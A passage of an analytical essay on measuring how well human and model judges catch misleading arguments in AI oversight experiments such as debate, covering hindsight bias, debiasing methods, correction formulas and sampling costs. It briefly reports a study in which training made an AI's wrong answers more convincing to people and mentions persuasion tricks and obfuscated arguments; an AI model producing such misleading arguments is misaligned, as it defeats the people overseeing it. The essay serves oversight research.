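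Liu and colleagues planned to test whether people and models judge differently, but dropped this comparison from the analysis. Their appendix still lists every model's verdict, so readers can count them.

The effect of the tricks is measured as half the difference between how often judges chose the first speaker when that speaker used a trick and how often they did so when the opponent used one. People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time in the first case and 49.7% in the second, which gives the shift of 8.6 percentage points. The models chose the first speaker in 125 of 192 verdicts (65%) in the first case and 28 of 192 (15%) in the second, which gives a shift of about 25 points.

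The figures do not show that models are three times as easy to manipulate as people, because Liu and colleagues used the same models to select the debates. A trick passed the screening only if it moved at least one of the six models in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Every debate that passed therefore had a shift of at least one model in six, or 16.7 points. This rule guarantees two-thirds of the models' 25-point shift, whatever the tricks would have done to models in a fresh test.

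A trick that has no effect could still pass. Suppose three models choose each side at first, and rewriting the speeches makes each model change its verdict one time in ten by chance. For the trick to pass, the three models that already chose its side must all keep their verdicts, which happens 73% of the time (0.9³), and at least one of the other three must switch, which happens 27% of the time. Both happen about 20% of the time (0.73 × 0.27). Since Liu and colleagues rewrote the debates that failed, the trick would pass after about five attempts on average, and would appear to have shifted the models' verdicts by at least 16.7 points.

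People took no part in the screening, so it did not inflate their 8.6 points in this way. That figure is a fair estimate of how much these debates move people, and it shows that tricks chosen because they worked on models also worked on people to some extent. It doesn't show that the models were good at choosing, because the versions that failed the screening might have moved people just as much or more. Testing this would require showing people those versions too.

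The screening also makes it hard to tell whether a larger effect on models means a larger effect on people. It removed every debate that had no effect or the opposite effect on the models, and these would have been the most useful for comparison. With only about five human judges per debate, the results for single debates are also too noisy to help. The averages for each type of trick are a little less noisy. Sticking to the judge's first impressions and writing at greater length had slightly larger effects than jargon and faulty logic, both on models (26 to 27 points compared with 24) and on people (9 to 11 points compared with 7). But the human estimates have margins of error of about 11 points, so this match could easily be a coincidence.

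The four debates without tricks give a cleaner comparison because they did not have to pass this test. In these debates, 71% of people chose the first speaker, while the models did so in only 9 of 24 verdicts. People were right 75% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. The models were right more often when the truthful side spoke second (8 of 12 verdicts) than when it spoke first (5 of 12).

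The numbers are small, but the full set of 68 debates shows the same reversal. The models were right 43% of the time when the truth came first and 63% when it came second, almost the exact opposite of people. The cause may be the stories rather than the order of speakers, but for someone who wants to use models as stand-ins, this matters less than the fact that the models did badly on different debates than people did.

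| Story | People who were right | Model verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | 72% | 51% |
| The diamond necklace | 66% | 34% |
| The leprechaun's trophy | 51% | 71% |
| The missing briefcase | 29% | 56% |

The human figures here cover the two-thirds of judges who explained their verdicts. An experimenter who trusted the models would have picked the diamond necklace as the story most likely to mislead people, although about two-thirds of people got it right. The same experimenter would have thought the missing briefcase was easier than average, although it fooled 71% of people. But models averaged 53% accuracy in this study and people averaged 52%, so a researcher who compared only the averages would have thought the models were excellent stand-ins. Four stories are too few to show that models generally rank debates badly.

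## Ways to correct or avoid the bias

A model judge may be wrong about different debates than people are, so a researcher may prefer to keep the human expert and try to remove the bias. The easiest way would be to warn the expert about it, but warnings don't seem to work. The forum post *Hindsight Bias* describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, in which people judged whether a city had been negligent in not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge. Of those who knew that a blockage at the bridge had later caused a flood, 57% found the city negligent. In another group, who also knew about the flood but were explicitly warned about hindsight, 56% did. Pohl and Hell tried warnings, repeated testing and feedback in *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing* (1996), and found that the bias did not decrease.

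Making people try harder doesn't seem to work either. Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, tested accountability, which means that people have to justify their judgments to others. Kennedy expected this to cure biases that come from a lack of effort, but not those that come from what a person knows, because having to justify a judgment doesn't change what is in someone's memory. The results fitted this prediction. Accountability stopped business students from giving too much weight to the latest information they had received, but it did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either students or professional auditors. (Tullis and Feder describe Kennedy's method as rewards and punishments, but having to justify a judgment is different from being paid for a good one. The effect of money on the bias is less clear.)

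Perhaps people need to be told what to think about. Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues tested this in *Can the curse of knowing be lifted* (2020), using new versions of Keysar's stories in which Tom sends June a message that could be sincere or sarcastic. In the first experiment, 229 employees of a Dutch banking group rated how June would take the message, from 1 (very sincere) to 7 (very sarcastic). About half first practised taking June's point of view by reading that she loved climbing and animals, then predicting four of her choices, such as whether she would rather go skydiving or visit a brewery.

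The practice made no difference. In *Taking Perspective in Communication*, Damen (2020) reports that when readers knew Tom had had a bad experience, their average rating was 3.08 with practice and 3.06 without. When they knew he had had a good one, it was about 2.1 in both groups. June could not know which it was, so the ratings should have been the same for good and bad experiences.

June's taste in outings has little to do with what she knows about Tom's dinner, so a more relevant exercise might have worked better. In the second experiment, some students had to say what the recipient of each message knew just before judging how the recipient would take it. The experimenters corrected any wrong answers. These students still expected recipients to notice sarcasm that only someone with inside information could recognise. One of Gerrig and colleagues' objections to Keysar's work was that some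 of his messages sounded sarcastic or sincere without any background. Damen and colleagues addressed this by using only recordings that uninformed listeners had found ambiguous.

These students knew that the recipient was uninformed and had confirmed it a moment earlier, so a note reminding a physicist that the judge has never studied buoyancy would probably help little.

### Imagining how it could be otherwise

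The most promising mental exercise is to explain how the other answer could have been right. In an experiment that followed Kennedy's early work on auditing, having people explain why a particular outcome might not have occurred eliminated the curse of knowledge. The review *Hindsight Bias* also recommends considering other causal explanations for an outcome. According to Hirt and Markman's *Multiple Explanation* (1995), the alternative need not be the exact opposite, because considering any plausible alternative leads people to think of several.

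Attempts to reduce hindsight bias have had mixed results overall. *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, 2012) tallies five studies in which people thought through alternative outcomes. The bias fell significantly on 10 of 18 questions and rose significantly on 2. The paper also cites a statistical summary of 95 studies of hindsight bias, which found an average bias of 0.39 standard deviations and no significant benefit from attempts to reduce it.

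Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker offer an explanation for the failures in *When Debiasing Backfires*. They gave 79 students Fischhoff's account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas. Most students also learned who had won, and some of these then had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. All the students who knew the outcome estimated how likely they would have thought it if they had not known.

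| What the students did | Average probability for the outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not learn the outcome | 48% |
| Learned it and listed nothing | 58% |
| Learned it and listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Learned it and had to list ten | 68% |

Listing ten alternatives doubled the bias, from about 10 percentage points to 20. The students found this hard, and Sanna and colleagues think they took that as a sign that the other side was never likely to win. Listing two alternatives was easy and lowered the bias to 6 points, but with about 20 students in each group, this could be due to chance.

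An expert could try the same exercise by writing down one or two ways a layperson might come to believe the bubble argument. Asking for a long list would be a mistake, because an expert who runs out of ideas after three may conclude that hardly anyone would believe the argument. Nobody seems to have tested this with arguments, so the figures for wars and audits are only a rough guide.

### Showing the expert what laypeople think

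If experts mainly lack information about laypeople, as Tullis and Feder believe, then giving them that information should help more than an exercise. In *Lifting the curse of knowing*, Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2021) gave 142 students stories about Tom's voicemails. In one, he attends a dull dance class and tells his friend Eileen that he "can't think of better ways to spend my Tuesday evenings". The students judged how sarcastic Eileen would find this, received either feedback or an irrelevant continuation of the story, and then judged it again.

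The bias disappeared in the group that read what happened next, which was that Eileen cycled home to look for her dancing shoes. After this feedback, the group's average rating was 1.43 whether Tom had been sarcastic or sincere. The group that learned only how accurate its answers were gave average ratings of 1.79 when Tom had been sarcastic and 1.37 when he had been sincere. In the group without feedback, these averages were 3.75 and 3.11.

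This result is less impressive than it looks because the students had just read how Eileen took the message. A better test is whether they judged the next story more accurately before reading its continuation. Their first ratings of the sarcastic messages averaged 3.91, compared with 4.34 without feedback, and this difference could be chance. The group that learned only how accurate its ratings were did much better, averaging 2.68. But every recipient in the experiment took the message as sincere, so these students may have noticed that low ratings were always right.

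Damen and colleagues ran a second experiment in which students judged each message only once. They conclude that feedback reduced the bias on later stories, but only when it described the recipient's reaction. Camerer's informed students received the true average forecast as feedback, and it did not noticeably help them. Perhaps people learn more from seeing how someone misunderstood a message than from learning how far off their own estimate was.

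Wu and colleagues found something similar with pictures. They recorded where people looked while trying to tell whether a blurred photograph contained a person. Other people, who had already seen the clear version, then estimated how many of the first group had said yes. Their estimates were less biased when they saw where the first group had looked.

For arguments, the equivalent would be to let the physicist read what lay judges wrote while deciding. The physicist might learn more about the bubble argument's appeal from one layperson's remark that the air "has to go somewhere" than from reflection alone. This method still needs some lay judges to write such remarks, but a few dozen of them could improve predictions about many more arguments.

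### Predicting before seeing the answer

One way to avoid the bias is to use experts who don't know the answer, since they have nothing to set aside. Wu and colleagues tested this with the same blurred photographs. They asked 97 people whether each photograph contained a person, then had three other groups of 20 estimate how many had said yes. One group first saw the clear photograph, another read a sentence giving the answer, and the third saw only the blurred version.

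If the 97 had found photographs with and without a person equally convincing, both kinds should have received the same estimates. The group that had seen the clear version gave estimates 35 percentage points higher for photographs with a person than for those without. The gap was 18 points for those who had only read the answer and 8 points for those who did not know it. Not knowing the answer removed more than three-quarters of the bias found in the group that had seen the clear version.

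The difference between 35 and 18 points may also matter for arguments. An expert who knows only that a conclusion is false is roughly like someone who read the sentence, while an expert who has found the flaw is more like someone who saw the clear photograph. If the analogy holds, researchers should collect experts' predictions before telling them what is wrong with the argument.

To use this method, an experimenter could give a physicist the arguments for both answers to the ice cube question without saying which is correct. Before seeing the solution, the physicist would write down which answer seems right, how confident they are, and what share of laypeople they expect to choose each answer. These notes may also help later, since Wu and colleagues mention a small study in which people showed less hindsight bias if they could consult a record of their earlier thoughts.

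Hiding the answer from an expert may fail because the expert may work it out. A physicist needs perhaps a minute to see through the bubble argument. The students who spotted the hidden difference in Loewenstein's pictures by themselves were as biased as those who had been told. Hiding works well when the answer depends on a story the expert has not read, but much less well when it depends on the expert's own subject. It is also of little use when the expert wrote the question.

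The experts' own verdicts are still useful. If 15 out of 100 physicists accept a false argument before they see the solution, at least 15% of laypeople probably would too. This lower limit could fail for an argument so technical that laypeople ignore it, but it doesn't require anyone to imagine knowing less than they do.

Hiding the answer could make an expert worse at ranking, since Tullis and Feder's students ranked trivia questions better when they had seen the answers. An experimenter could avoid this by asking the expert for percentages before showing the answer, and asking afterwards which arguments are the most misleading. The experimenter would use the percentages to estimate the risk and the later judgments to choose arguments for further tests.

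### People who learned the answer recently

Another option is to replace the expert with someone who has just learned the subject. A student who passed a first physics course last month may still remember which parts were confusing. In the studies of mobile phones and algebra, people with less expertise made better predictions than those with the most.

But recent learning doesn't prevent the bias by itself. Most of the informed people in experiments on the curse of knowledge had learned the answer minutes earlier, and they were still biased. Tullis and Feder suspect that their students discounted some of what they knew because they could remember learning it during the experiment. They expect the bias to grow once people forget where their knowledge came from. If so, recent learners would lose their advantage over time, so researchers should ask them for predictions soon after the lesson.

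Experience with the task may matter more than how recently someone learned the subject. In *Debiasing the curse of knowledge and audit judgement*, Reeve, Holmes and colleagues (2001) studied auditors at the Sydney office of a large accounting firm as they evaluated a company's internal controls. Auditors with relevant experience were less affected by knowing the outcome. This conflicts with the finding that expert phone users made the worst predictions. The difference may be that auditors regularly judge what someone could have known at the time, whereas using a phone gives no practice at predicting how beginners will perform. If so, an experienced tutor would be a better stand-in than a research physicist, although evidence that teachers overestimate their students suggests the tutor would be biased too.

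Researchers could also show students the bubble argument on the first day of a course, record their conclusions, teach them about buoyancy, and then ask them to predict what the next class will conclude. The students' first conclusions come from real non-experts and need no correction. Comparing them with the later predictions would show how much the lesson had distorted the students' view of beginners, and therefore how far to trust predictions from other recent learners.

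### Experts who only score

Researchers can avoid the problem altogether by having experts decide only which answers are correct and non-experts supply all the verdicts. To limit the cost, they can test a sample of the arguments. The sample has to be random, because an expert who picks the arguments can leave out the most deceptive ones.

For a fixed number of verdicts, testing many arguments with a few judges each is usually better than testing a few arguments with many judges each. Suppose that false arguments fool 40% of laypeople on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between arguments, and that the budget covers 500 verdicts, each from a different person. The margin of error for the average is about 10 points with 20 arguments and 25 judges for each, but under 6 points with 100 arguments and 5 judges for each, because the result depends less on which arguments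 happen to be in the sample.

A researcher who also needs to know which arguments are the most misleading could take those that fooled at least four out of five judges and show them to new judges. The new judges are necessary because some arguments will have fooled that many by luck, so the first results for the selected arguments will be too high on average.

A random sample can easily miss a rare danger. If 2 arguments in 200 would fool almost everyone, a random sample of 100 has about a one-in-four chance of containing neither. An expert can help by supplementing the random sample with arguments that look especially persuasive. The experimenter should keep the results for these extra arguments separate, so that they don't distort the estimate of the average.

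### Correcting the prediction

If the bias were regular enough, researchers could correct experts' biased predictions with arithmetic. This proposal follows from Camerer's model, but none of the experiments on debate or consultancy has tested it.

In that model, an expert's prediction â depends on the lay judges' real accuracy a:

â = a + ω(1 − a)

Solving this for a gives the correction:

a = (â − ω) / (1 − ω)

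To use it, researchers first need to know ω. They have lay judges assess a set of arguments, ask the expert to predict the results, and rearrange the same equation:

ω = (â − a) / (1 − a)

If the judges are right 60% of the time and the expert predicted 80%, ω is 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. If the expert then predicts 85% for a new oversight method that no layperson has tried, the corrected estimate is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.70. If ω were 0.6, the estimate would be (0.85 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.625, so a method that seemed close to a 90% standard would be wrong more than a third of the time.

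The correction also multiplies any error in the prediction by 1/(1 − ω), which is 2 when ω is 0.5, 2.5 when it is 0.6 and 10 when it is 0.9. If ω is 0.5, an expert who says 89% instead of 85% raises the corrected estimate from 70% to 78%. Averaging the predictions of several experts would reduce random errors like this one. A very biased expert predicts nearly the same high figure for every method, so little information is left to recover.

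The estimate of ω is uncertain too. If the 60% came from 100 verdicts, the judges' real accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, which would put ω between 0.60 and 0.33. The corrected estimate for the new method would lie between 62.5% and 77.5%. Asking 100 laypeople to try the new method directly would give a margin of about 9 points either way. That is only slightly wider, and it doesn't depend on the model being right. The correction saves money only if researchers can use the same ω for many methods.

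Correcting an expert's predictions with a single estimate of ω isn't safe if ω varies between arguments. In the earlier example, three false arguments would fool 20%, 50% and 80% of laypeople, but the expert predicted 18%, 25% and 8%. The correction for a false argument is to divide the prediction by 1 − ω. If lay judges see only the first two arguments, they accept the conclusion 35% of the time on average, compared with a predicted 21.5%, which gives an ω of about 0.39. Applying this correction to the third argument raises the prediction from 8% to only 13%, far below the actual 80%. The third argument also stays at the bottom of the ranking, because dividing every prediction by the same number doesn't change their order.

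A change in the AI system can cause the same failure. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training raised people's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 65%. An expert with an ω of 0.40 would predict about 25% before training and 39% after it, and the correction would recover both true figures. But if the new errors were harder for laypeople to see and just as obvious to the expert, the expert would predict 25% both times, and the corrected estimate would stay at 41%. In effect, ω would have risen to 0.62, and the researchers would find out only by testing the trained model on people.

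A standard technique from survey research avoids most of these problems. The expert predicts the result for every argument, lay judges assess a random sample, and the researchers add the average error in the sample to the average prediction for the whole set. For example, an expert might predict that 400 arguments will fool 20% of people on average. If the expert predicted 21% for the sampled arguments but they actually fooled 41%, the error is 20 points, and the estimate for all 400 is 20% + 20 points = 40%.

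This estimate is right on average whether or not ω varies, because it uses the error in the sample and assumes nothing about its cause. If the expert tracks the differences between arguments well, the estimate is also more precise than one based on the lay verdicts alone. However, it gives only an average and needs new lay verdicts whenever the system changes.

### What each method costs

The table compares the work needed to assess 200 false arguments. It assumes ten minutes for a lay verdict, two for an expert's prediction, and five if the expert also writes down reasons. An hour of an expert's time usually costs more than an hour of a layperson's.

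| Method | Hours of work | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert lists two ways a layperson could be misled, then predicts | 17 | Much of the bias may remain |
| Expert predicts before seeing the answer | 7 | The expert may work out the answer |
| Expert's predictions corrected with an ω from 100 lay verdicts | 23 | ω may differ for other arguments |
| 500 lay verdicts on a random sample of 100 arguments | 83 | The sample may miss a few very misleading arguments |
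| 100 lay verdicts on every argument | 3,333 | A better liar could write worse ones |

The random sample costs more than the methods that rely mainly on an expert, but far less than a full panel, and it needs no theory of how experts think. Two working weeks of lay judges' time is also a modest amount to spend on testing whether an oversight method is safe. Expert predictions make more sense for early decisions, such as which of twenty draft protocols to try first, where a mistake does little harm and real judges will later test whatever the experts choose.

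The UK AI Security Institute wants more trials with people. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues published by the institute, lists biased judgment and the difficulty of checking work beyond one's expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision. The institute's research agenda asks researchers to test oversight protocols empirically, and to have people carry them out where language models are not yet capable enough. It recommends testing the experimental design in small trials first, because the early debates at OpenAI revealed flaws in the rules that larger studies could then avoid.

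Two of AISI's proposed trials would test ideas that so far rest on informed people's expectations or on theory. One would check whether cross-examination helps human judges, which Barnes and Christiano believed but did not measure. AISI warns that this trial needs careful design because experimenters cannot copy a human debater. The other would have people carry out prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to handle obfuscated arguments. AISI also asks whether small changes to a protocol's inputs lead people to very different results, and whether judges do better with more time, a chance to question the model, or more weight on confident verdicts.

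The agenda does not include a comparison of experts' predictions with lay verdicts, but any of these trials could add one with almost no extra work. Before judging begins, the researchers and a few outside experts would each record how often they expect the judges to be right and which false arguments they expect to be most convincing. Only some of the outside experts would see the answers first. The difference between their predictions and those of the outside experts who had not seen the answers would give the first direct measurement of ω for arguments in an oversight experiment.
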